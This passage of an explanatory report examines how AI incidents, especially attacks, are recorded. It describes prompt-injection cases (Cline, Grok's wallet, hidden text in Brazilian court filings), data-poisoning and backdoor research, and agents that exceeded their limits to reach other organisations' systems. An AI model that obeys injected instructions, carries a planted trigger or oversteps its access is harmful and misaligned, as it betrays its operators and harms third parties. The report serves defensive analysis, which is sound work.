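# Corporate reporting of AI incidents and whether its data can keep pace with new attack methods

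## What counts as an AI incident, an attack and a record

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Companies, volunteers and governments keep records of these events so that people can learn from failures and try not to repeat them, much as aviation keeps records of crashes. The best-known public collections include the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative; the AIAAIC Repository, which also takes submissions from the public; and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

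Some of these incidents are attacks, in which someone deliberately makes an AI system behave in unintended ways, reveal confidential information or stop working. New attack methods keep appearing, and records of their use may follow months later or never. People do not fully agree on what counts as an incident, which partly determines how long recording takes and how much is left out.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

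Much later work builds on the OECD's definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four harms: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The wording took more than 18 months of deliberation, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Psychological harm falls under health, while financial loss and damage to a company's reputation fall under property. An attack that hijacks a company's chatbot is therefore an incident even if it harms only the company's reputation. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so a fraudster can cause an AI incident with a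 tool that works as intended.

In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In practice, the label can also be applied to articles that are closer to warnings than to near misses. AIM collects news articles and explains its labels in machine-written notes. According to one note on the OECD's site, an article about how AI might be used for espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks was a "hazard" because no harm had yet occurred.

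*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ mainly in whether they require actual harm. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" together, and the AIAAIC Repository includes potential harm. The EU AI Act's "serious incident", the term that triggers a provider's duty to report, requires harm that has happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harms and near misses, and reserves "hazard" for a condition of the system that exists before any event. The same near miss is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions, while the EU's serious-incident rule does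 not require anyone to report it.

### Security incidents and vulnerabilities

A narrower term, "AI security incident", covers attacks. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, define it using the OECD's four harms, with the added condition that the event also affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Confidentiality fails when information, such as a model's parameters, reaches people who should not have it. Integrity fails when data or outputs stop being accurate and complete, and availability fails when authorised users can no longer use the system.

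Read literally, this would include an accidental server fault. To filter out such cases, the reporting form that Bieringer and colleagues drew up includes a question about whether there is evidence that somebody purposely targeted the system's security. In their example of a "no", a user unknowingly asks a system about a disease missing from its training data and gets a wrong answer.

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit to cause an AI security incident, whether or not anyone has done so. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows an international standard that defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. An attack can fail, leaving at most a near miss rather than an incident, and some databases have no place for near misses.

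Vulnerabilities and incidents also do not correspond one to one. In early 2026, Cline, which makes a popular AI coding tool, was using Anthropic's model Claude to sort bug reports that outsiders filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against this assistant, then exploited a weakness in how GitHub's automated builds store files, to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February the actor published an unauthorised release with a token that should no longer have worked. This one incident involved at least three weaknesses, of which only the first, the assistant's vulnerability to prompt injection, was in an AI system. Fixing any one of the three might well have prevented the incident.

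One weakness can also lead to many incidents, because products built on the same model inherit its weaknesses, and each product that an attacker exploits can produce a separate incident. The total then depends on the counting convention. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, while the AIID groups similar cases as "variants" under the first one. The number of incidents is therefore not a direct count of weaknesses or attacks.

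### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

The Cline case was an attack on AI, because the intruder turned somebody else's system against its owner. In an attack made with AI, the system follows the attacker's instructions to harm someone else. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million financial scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. They also mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, a failure that involved no attacker.

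Accidents and attacks need different remedies because, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. A report on an attack therefore needs details about the attacker that a report on an accident does not. Some recent cases are hard to classify as either. Pustozerova and colleagues point to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. For those organisations, these were security incidents in the ordinary sense. But they were not AI security incidents as Bieringer and colleagues define them, because no outsider had compromised the agents.

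Most published totals combine attacks on AI with other kinds of incidents. Bieringer and colleagues reviewed nine collections as of July 2026 and found that five, including AIM, the AIID and the case studies of the US non-profit MITRE, contained ethical failures, conventional security problems, attacks on AI and offensive uses of AI. Only one, the AI Risk Database, covered only AI security. The OECD's running list of roughly 19,565 incidents and hazards includes a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts 9,001 incidents from three databases by type of risk. It places 43% under "malicious actors and misuse" and 13% under "AI system safety", but neither category separates attacks on AI from other incidents.

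*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists six ways in which an AI system may relate to an incident. The list includes malicious use of AI but not attacks on the AI itself, so a person reporting such an attack must choose "direct cause", "other" or another option that roughly fits. A rising total of AI incidents, on its own, is very weak evidence that attacks on AI are rising.

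### Five kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard classification of attacks on AI systems. The classification leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. Five of its classes matter most here.

- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from or retrieves, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The damage may spread over everything the model does or touch only a few chosen cases.
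- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. On other inputs the model can work normally, and ordinary testing may therefore miss it.
- An adversarial input is one that an attacker crafts to make a deployed model err. Researchers have, for example, altered images of stop signs so that a vision system took them for speed-limit signs.
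- Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its reading matter as one stream of text. The attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them.
- Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it queries. The service keeps running throughout, so its owner may notice nothing.

The boundaries between types of attack are not always clear. Malicious instructions in a document that an agent retrieves look like poisoned data, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that they act while the model is in use, not during its training. The word "poisoning" can also mislead. A keyword search for poisoning attacks would pick up the "cache poisoning" in the Cline case, even though it tampered with stored software components that no model had learned from.

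### The chain of dates

Between a new attack and a record that others can analyse lie six dates:

1. Technique first shown: somebody publishes a working demonstration.
2. First real use: an attacker tries it on a system in service.
3. Detection: the operator or an outsider notices.
4. Report by the company: the operator tells a customer, an authority, investors or the public.
5. Public record: an entry appears where anyone can read it.
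6. Coded record: an analyst classifies the entry by attack, target and harm, so that others can count and compare it.

Two intervals matter most. The technique-to-case delay runs from the first public demonstration of a method to its first recorded use against a real system. The recording delay runs from an incident to its appearance in a given database or filing, so an incident that appears in several of them has a separate delay for each.

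Cline's case is unusually well documented, but its dates are still hard to put in a simple order. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, dates the flaw to 21 December 2025 and the first private report to Cline to 1 January 2026. After further messages brought no fix, the researcher published on 9 February, 39 days after the first report. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow that day but deleted the wrong token. The unauthorised release followed on 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. An outside firm's monitor flagged it 14 minutes later, and Cline's *Post-mortem* puts the exposure at about eight hours. A public security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), appeared on 19 February.

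The AIID took more than five months to record the incident, compared with two days for the advisory database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives 1618 as the last incident number added to the AIID by the end of July, so number 1680 must have been added later. The date of first use is also uncertain. The AIID gives 17 February, the day of the release, but the researcher found suspicious failures in Cline's build system from 31 January to 3 February, and somebody may have broken in by then.

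### Where a report can go

The fourth and fifth dates depend on the channel.

- A vendor's disclosure or bug bounty programme takes private reports of weaknesses from outside researchers.
- CVE, a public system, gives each known software vulnerability an identifier.
- The CERT Coordination Center publishes vulnerability notes in a machine-readable format.
- Security advisories warn the users of a software package about affected versions.
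- MITRE ATLAS catalogues attack techniques against AI systems, with case studies.
- The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects user-submitted cases on security, ethics and performance, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes it.
- The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from anyone and also draw on the news.
- AIM gathers its entries from news media.
- Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, inform investors of events that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important.
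- Reports to authorities cover serious incidents under the EU AI Act and "critical safety incidents" under California's law SB 53.

A case can drop out at any step. Some techniques are never recorded in real use. Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature but few documented operational incidents. They cite studies in which attackers preferred phishing and stolen passwords because they were cheaper and more reliable. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before Cline and others gave agents such broad access, so the preference may be shifting.

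Failed detection keeps more incidents out of the record. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Only monitors can catch an attack that no person notices. A slow attack may also last longer than the logs that record it, since the EU AI Act only requires logs to be kept for six months.

People also need a channel for reporting problems to the vendor. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) covers the policies of 264 AI vendors, 36% of which had no disclosure channel. Even where a channel exists, publication can lag. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures the days between the reservation of a CVE identifier and its publication, when the vendor knows of the flaw but the public does not. The full delay from discovery to publication is at least this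 long, because discovery comes before reservation.

Bieringer and colleagues add that most incident databases rely on media articles, not on reports from the companies concerned, so a case that no journalist covers may never be recorded. Recorded incidents can still be left out of an analysis. The AIID's editors have not applied any of its several classification schemes to the whole database. *Whose Risks Count?* starts with 9,001 incidents but excludes 6,771 because no company or other actor implicated in them files with the SEC, and another 329 because the filings do not cover the right dates. It compares the remaining 1,901 with what companies told their investors.

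## Data poisoning: from laboratory result to recorded case

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on data poisoning. Yet Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues wrote in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale training dataset. Experiments have since come much closer to how companies build AI systems. The few real cases on record are mostly other kinds of attack, such as abuse of a chatbot in public or tampering with image search results, and people noticed them without having to inspect a model.

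### What researchers have shown

Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could get bad data into a training set. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it, even if the original image was harmless. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

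To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered image requests only with "not found" errors, so nobody received poisoned data. They tested the attack on a private copy instead. After they replaced 1,000 of some 400 million images, a model trained on the result misclassified the target image in 60% of cases.

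The same paper describes a second weakness, in datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves the vandalism permanently. The researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted a check that each downloaded file matches the original.

All of this was a demonstration with no victims. Bieringer and colleagues still list the paper alongside actual attacks, as an example of how attacks can affect real-world systems. Anyone counting cases from such a list could easily confuse demonstrations with attacks.

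Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an implausible amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish.

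The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the model's output is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

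Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Anthropic describes the experiment as one on "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The 72 models never went through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which might have removed the backdoor. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

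A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives that later training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived. When the trigger was the kind of ordinary text that might already be on the target's machines, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Smaller models were less susceptible.

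The 0.1% share comes to about 100 million tokens (word fragments), roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. So 250 documents would not necessarily be enough to produce more dangerous behaviour. Still, the attack on the largest model sometimes worked with only half a million tokens, close to the number in those 250 documents.

Attackers would still have to get their text into the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment sections, where strangers can write on pages they do not own. They inserted text into copies of crawled pages rather than live sites, then ran the copies through the kind of filters that dataset makers use. Of the sampled pages, 3.4% had comments; text extraction kept 71.9% of the insertions; and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplied together,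 these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page that an attacker's text would reach the final dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

Graf and colleagues found a less alarming eventual effect. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and later training on clean data removed much of the resulting bias. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and models with 709 million kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with attacks succeeding more often in larger models. Both findings may be right, because Graf's team studied a general preference, while Hu's team studied a reaction to a trigger, which clean training may seldom affect. Neither team tested a model close in size to today's leading systems.

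### Why a poisoned model is hard to notice

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot built on another company's model. Somebody had planted text on public web pages. Months later a crawler copied the pages, a dataset maker filtered them, and the developer trained the model on them. By the time the chatbot misbehaves, the tampering may be a year old and several organisations removed from the bank. The bank cannot see the training data behind the misbehaviour, and the developer, which has the data, may never hear that anything went wrong.

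The bank's own tests would probably miss the poisoning, because nobody would think to type the trigger. On ordinary command-line tasks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never produced the malicious command. On general ability tests, the largest averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Even a good guess at the trigger may not reveal the poisoning, since Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that closely resembled the real one.

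Poison that needs no trigger can make the whole model slightly worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this as Δ, the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text:

Δ = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1

In experiments, the performance a model lost to poisoning, Δ, was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Calculating Δ required training a second model on clean data for each poisoned one, with the same design, amount of data and training schedule. A company that suspects poisoning normally has no such model for comparison, and a slightly weak model could just as well be the result of poor data or an unlucky training run.

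Specialised defences against data poisoning need access that most victims lack. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by stage. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious samples; during training, it can limit their influence; afterwards, it can examine the model's internals using a small set of clean data. The bank can do none of these because it rents its model through an online service.

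A wrong answer caused by data poisoning can also look like an ordinary error, since language models make plenty of mistakes without any attacker. Staff who see a strange answer will probably file it as a bug, in which case the company cannot report it as an attack, even if the law requires it to.

### The recorded cases

Four real cases have at least approximate dates. The table gives the date of each event, or the publication date if that is the only one available.

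| Case | Date | Who noticed | Did an affected company report it? | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot | March 2016 | Users and journalists, within hours | Yes, Microsoft apologised publicly | Twitter users; poisoning disputed |
| VirusTotal malware samples | By March 2023 at the latest | Researchers at McAfee | No company report cited | Antivirus vendors whose products misclassified files |
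| Google Images results | 2017 or 2020, depending on the record | Outsiders | Google responded after the images came to light | Jewish people and users of the search engine |
| Assistants' memories | Published February 2026 | Microsoft's researchers | Yes, but as a survey of attempts | Nobody counted them |

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on 23 March 2016. It soon began posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft suspended its Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In an apology stored in the AI Incident Database, the company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

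The attack was poisoning only if Tay learned from the abuse rather than merely echoing it. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me", and that other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Repeating a phrase on command does not require changing the model. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, first argued that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations, then withdrew the claim for lack of evidence. *TayAndYou*, an essay on Smerity.com, argues that many of the offending tweets closely copied older ones, that the training data were therefore toxic before the launch, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

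A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, also stored by the AI Incident Database, takes the opposite view, that Tay absorbed the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its example is an innocent question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, to which Tay replied by calling Hitler "the inventor of atheism". Exploring Possibility Space treats the same tweet as an ordinary garbled sentence from a program trained on a large body of text. One tweet cannot settle whether Tay was poisoned, and the claim remains unproven without Microsoft's logs or code, which might settle it.

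Databases label the Tay case differently. MITRE's catalogue of attacks lists it as "Tay Poisoning", and PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of that record, names users of the message board 4chan as the attackers. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, a machine-assigned classification puts Tay under "exposure to toxic content", with "AI" as the cause and "unintentional" as the intent. An analyst who searched these machine-assigned labels for deliberate attacks would miss one of the best-known cases.

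VirusTotal is a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. AVID (2023) recounts that McAfee researchers noticed a set of ransomware samples uploaded there with the same compile time, and found that somebody had used a tool to mutate one original file into many variants. MITRE's early text on the case, in a copy hosted by Hack Liberty, adds that several vendors began to classify the files as ransomware even though most would not run. It describes this as poisoning of the vendors' models. AVID's entry is based on MITRE's case study and is dated 31 March 2023, so the event happened no later than that. MITRE's text names a McAfee researcher as the reporter but cites no source document, so a reader cannot easily check how many models were trained on the files or whether any customer was harmed.

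The image search case is better documented, though its dates are less clear. Searches for "Jewish baby strollers" returned pictures of ovens, allegedly because of a coordinated hate campaign. So few people searched for the phrase that a small number of images could dominate the results. Search Engine Roundtable quotes public replies from Bing and Google staff on 25 and 26 September 2020, after outsiders had flagged the images. The Forward's *Search ‘Jewish baby carriage,’ Google will return images of ovens* also includes a statement acknowledging the "disturbing results".

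The AI Incident Database lists the event twice. *Incident 88* places it in October 2020, after those replies. The newer record, *Incident 1057*, is dated 15 August 2017 in the database's list of incidents that affected Google Images users. The 2017 date may refer to when the images first appeared, not when they were discovered, but delays calculated from the two records would differ by about three years. In this case the database does apply the labels "malicious actors and misuse" and "intentional".

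Attackers can also use the public repositories from which developers download ready-made models and software. Bieringer and colleagues cite a 2023 AVID entry on malicious AI dependencies, which are harmful software components that AI projects rely on. Like the tampered Cline release, such components belong in a count of supply-chain attacks but are not necessarily data poisoning. A downloaded model with a backdoor would count as poisoning, and would probably be harder to spot, because people can't work out what its parameters do by reading them, as they often can with program code.

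The most recent case concerns the notes that some AI assistants keep about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A click opens the user's assistant with a prewritten prompt that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In a 60-day review of links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all ordinary businesses looking for promotion. The method combines prompt injection, which delivers the instruction, with data poisoning, since the instruction corrupts stored data that the assistant consults later.

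Microsoft makes Copilot, one of the targeted assistants, so in this case an affected company did publish its findings. But it counted attempts, not users who had received biased advice, and it noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Victims would struggle to report these cases themselves, because someone who gets a slanted recommendation weeks after the click has little reason to connect the two. The search tool that Microsoft suggests to companies covers at most the past 30 days.

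Microsoft's publication led to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), dated two days later. The entry's machine-written summary contains an incorrect figure of "over 50 companies". Microsoft had counted 31 companies, and the figure of 50 referred to prompts.

### Whether few records mean few attacks

The list is short, and the simplest explanation is that attackers rarely bother. Charles Clancy of MITRE Labs took roughly this view of attacks on AI in general, saying in Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* that AI is typically not an adversary's first avenue. Phishing takes less effort, and the results of poisoning are particularly uncertain. An attacker who plants text today may not know which model will ingest it, or when, and Graf and colleagues estimate that nearly all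 of it will be lost before it reaches a model.

When Microsoft announced the catalogue that later became MITRE ATLAS, it reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over four years. It also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. This is thin evidence about poisoning, because the forecast combines three techniques and neither it nor the reported increase is a count of poisoning cases.

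A stronger reason to doubt the objection is that the record is skewed towards poisoning that is easy to see. Tay's tweets were public, anyone could see the ovens, the malware samples shared a compile time, and the memory prompts were readable in the links. None of the four cases was a hidden backdoor in a language model's training data, the attack that researchers have studied most closely since 2023.

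An empty record proves little when detection is poor. Assume, for illustration, that each hidden attack has a 1% chance of reaching a public database. Even 298 attacks would then leave no record about 5% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05. Nobody knows the true chance, so the absence of records does little to distinguish between no such attacks and dozens of them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies, monthly updates and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Faster cataloguing will not make an empty record much more informative, however, because somebody has to notice an attack before MITRE can catalogue it.

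A deliberate search is better evidence than an absence of reports, and Carlini and colleagues carried one out. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images from those in the original dataset. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they compared images by appearance and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million of 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image by August 2022, usually for reasons unrelated to an attack, so the researchers checked a sample of a few thousand and found none that looked malicious.

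That is evidence that this particular method was rare or unused at the time, at least in those two datasets. It does not cover text, later years or other ways of getting data into a training set. The original LAION files no longer existed, so the researchers could compare only numerical summaries of the images and would have missed any change too subtle to alter a summary.

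## Adversarial inputs and prompt injection: from laboratory result to recorded case

Adversarial inputs and prompt injection act on a model that is already in service, so the effect often appears within seconds. If an email tricks a company's AI assistant into forwarding an inbox to a stranger, the company will still have both the email and the forwarded messages the next morning. Such attacks are therefore easier to record than data poisoning, where the damage may appear months after the tampering, with several organisations in between. Many still go unrecorded, often because they look like ordinary errors or because the input has disappeared.

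### Simple tricks and optimised inputs

Research on adversarial inputs long focused on gradients, which show how a model's output would shift with each small change to its input. An attacker who can calculate the gradient can use it to search for a tiny change that causes an error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined whether anyone outside a laboratory used this method. Its search of the AIID found no incident that stemmed from such inputs.

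They then looked for unreported attacks. A cybersecurity company gave them data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old tricks and no evidence that attackers had used gradients.

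In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal who is paid by results might well prefer the quicker method, but researchers mostly measured attacks by the number of queries they took. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

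This is good evidence that simple tricks worked, but weaker evidence that nobody used gradients. An optimised page that completely fooled the detector would not have been among the 9,000, because the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out gradient-based attacks and call for better forensic methods for adversarial inputs.

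Later work has not overturned their finding, though some of it only repeats it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about systems that detect network intrusions, cites them for the absence of concrete evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) allows for an attacker who needs no gradients and instead makes random changes, keeping whichever works best.

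In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, and found that many involved no malicious attacker. In one, outsiders worked out which strings of text the antivirus product Cylance associated with trusted software, and malicious files containing those strings then passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues class this as a disclosure to the vendor, possibly without any confirmed criminal use. They still consider adversarial inputs the most realistic of the attacks they studied, because an attacker needs only ordinary access to the service.

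They also explain why a company might sensibly leave a model undefended. Making a model harder to fool usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the hardened model gives up. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, all errors cost the same and hardening is free, the two models break even when:

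z = pA

With an accuracy A of 95% and an attack rate p of 1%, the company should accept a defense that lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. Few companies can measure p, so they might estimate it from incident records. But if those records miss attacks, the estimate will be too low, and companies will have little reason to pay for the monitoring that would correct it.

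### Prompt injection since 2022

An attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary language, without computing gradients. Preamble, an AI security company, says it privately warned OpenAI about the problem in May 2022. That September the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that text given to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could override its instructions. On 12 September the programmer Simon Willison named the technique "prompt injection". Within days, Twitter users were using it to make a remote-work promotion bot post absurd messages. This case came about a week after the public demonstration, although the harm was little more than embarrassment.

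In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for someone else. One of the earliest CVE identifiers for prompt injection followed in April 2023, for a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. An injected instruction could make the application run an attacker's code.

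Later, in November 2024, a player persuaded Freysa, an AI agent guarding a prize fund, to hand over about $47,000. The game invited people to try this, so it was not really a theft. By 2025 companies were connecting agents to email, files and code. In July 2025 somebody inserted file-deletion instructions into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, though Amazon said no customer resources were affected. In the Cline compromise of February 2026, the attacker went further and used the stolen credentials to publish software that people installed.

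### Hidden text in a Brazilian court file

According to *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a note for employers by the law firm Mintz, a court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers in May 2026 over a petition that contained instructions for an AI system, written in white letters on a white background. The instructions were to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever else anyone asked the AI to do.

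Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, found the text, blocked it and warned the user. The judge examined the passage himself before deciding what to do, according to the court system's account in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026). Defendants normally contest petitions, so the lawyers may have been trying to fool their opponents' AI rather than the court's.

The only report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* comes from the court that developed Galileu. The court disclosed the attempt, how its tool responded and the security guidelines that the response followed. But the hidden text had failed, so the incident reflected well on the court. If it had worked, the court might not have noticed, let alone issued a press release.

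The records disagree even in this simple case. The court's account dates the ruling to "Wednesday (May 12th)", but 12 May 2026 was a Tuesday, and the AIID uses 13 May. The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), an AIM entry, describes Galileu as "intentionally misled", but the attack failed according to the court's account, which makes it a near miss.

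Similar cases soon followed. The OECD's *Brazilian Superior Court Investigates AI Prompt Injection Fraud in Legal Petitions* (2026) covers hidden commands aimed at another court's system. In July a court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu detected another hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

By August, prompt injection had reached a Connecticut court that does not use AI. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) describes the attempt, which had no AI system to act on. The judge sanctioned the plaintiff anyway, reasoning that a concealed falsehood is improper even if its target never reads it, as 404 Media reported. Failed attempts in court leave a record because courts keep filings and publish rulings, but a company whose software blocks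 the same text has no comparable reason to disclose it.

### A cryptocurrency transfer in Morse code

On 4 May 2026 a user of the social network X obtained tokens worth about $200,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot, a trading bot, could move money from the wallet. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user first sent the wallet a digital membership token. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* concludes that this token expanded the wallet's transfer privileges.

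The user then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot. Grok reportedly posted the message in plain English and tagged the bot, which transferred 3 billion DRB tokens. Grok had translated the message as asked, and Bankrbot had followed an instruction that appeared to come from an authorised account. The weakness was in how the two systems were connected, so testing either one alone might have missed it.

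Outsiders could see much of this without help from xAI or Bankr, the company behind the bot, because Grok's reply was on X and the transfer was on a public blockchain. The AIID's two reports come from Dexerto, an entertainment news site, and Giskard, an AI testing company. The record contains no response from xAI or Bankr. CryptoSlate could not examine the original prompt, which had disappeared from X, and relied on other people's descriptions of it. Those descriptions mention Morse code and possibly other formatting tricks, so the exact method remains uncertain.

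The loss is uncertain too. Giskard puts it at $150,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives one range of $150,000–$200,000 and another of about $155,000–$180,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens quickly, but some linked funds were later returned, so the final loss may have been smaller.

The AIID probably took at least six weeks to add the case as number 1556. In Atherton's list of new records, number 1549 is about an event on 17 June, so if the database assigns numbers in order, it cannot have created number 1556 before then.

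### Account takeovers at Meta

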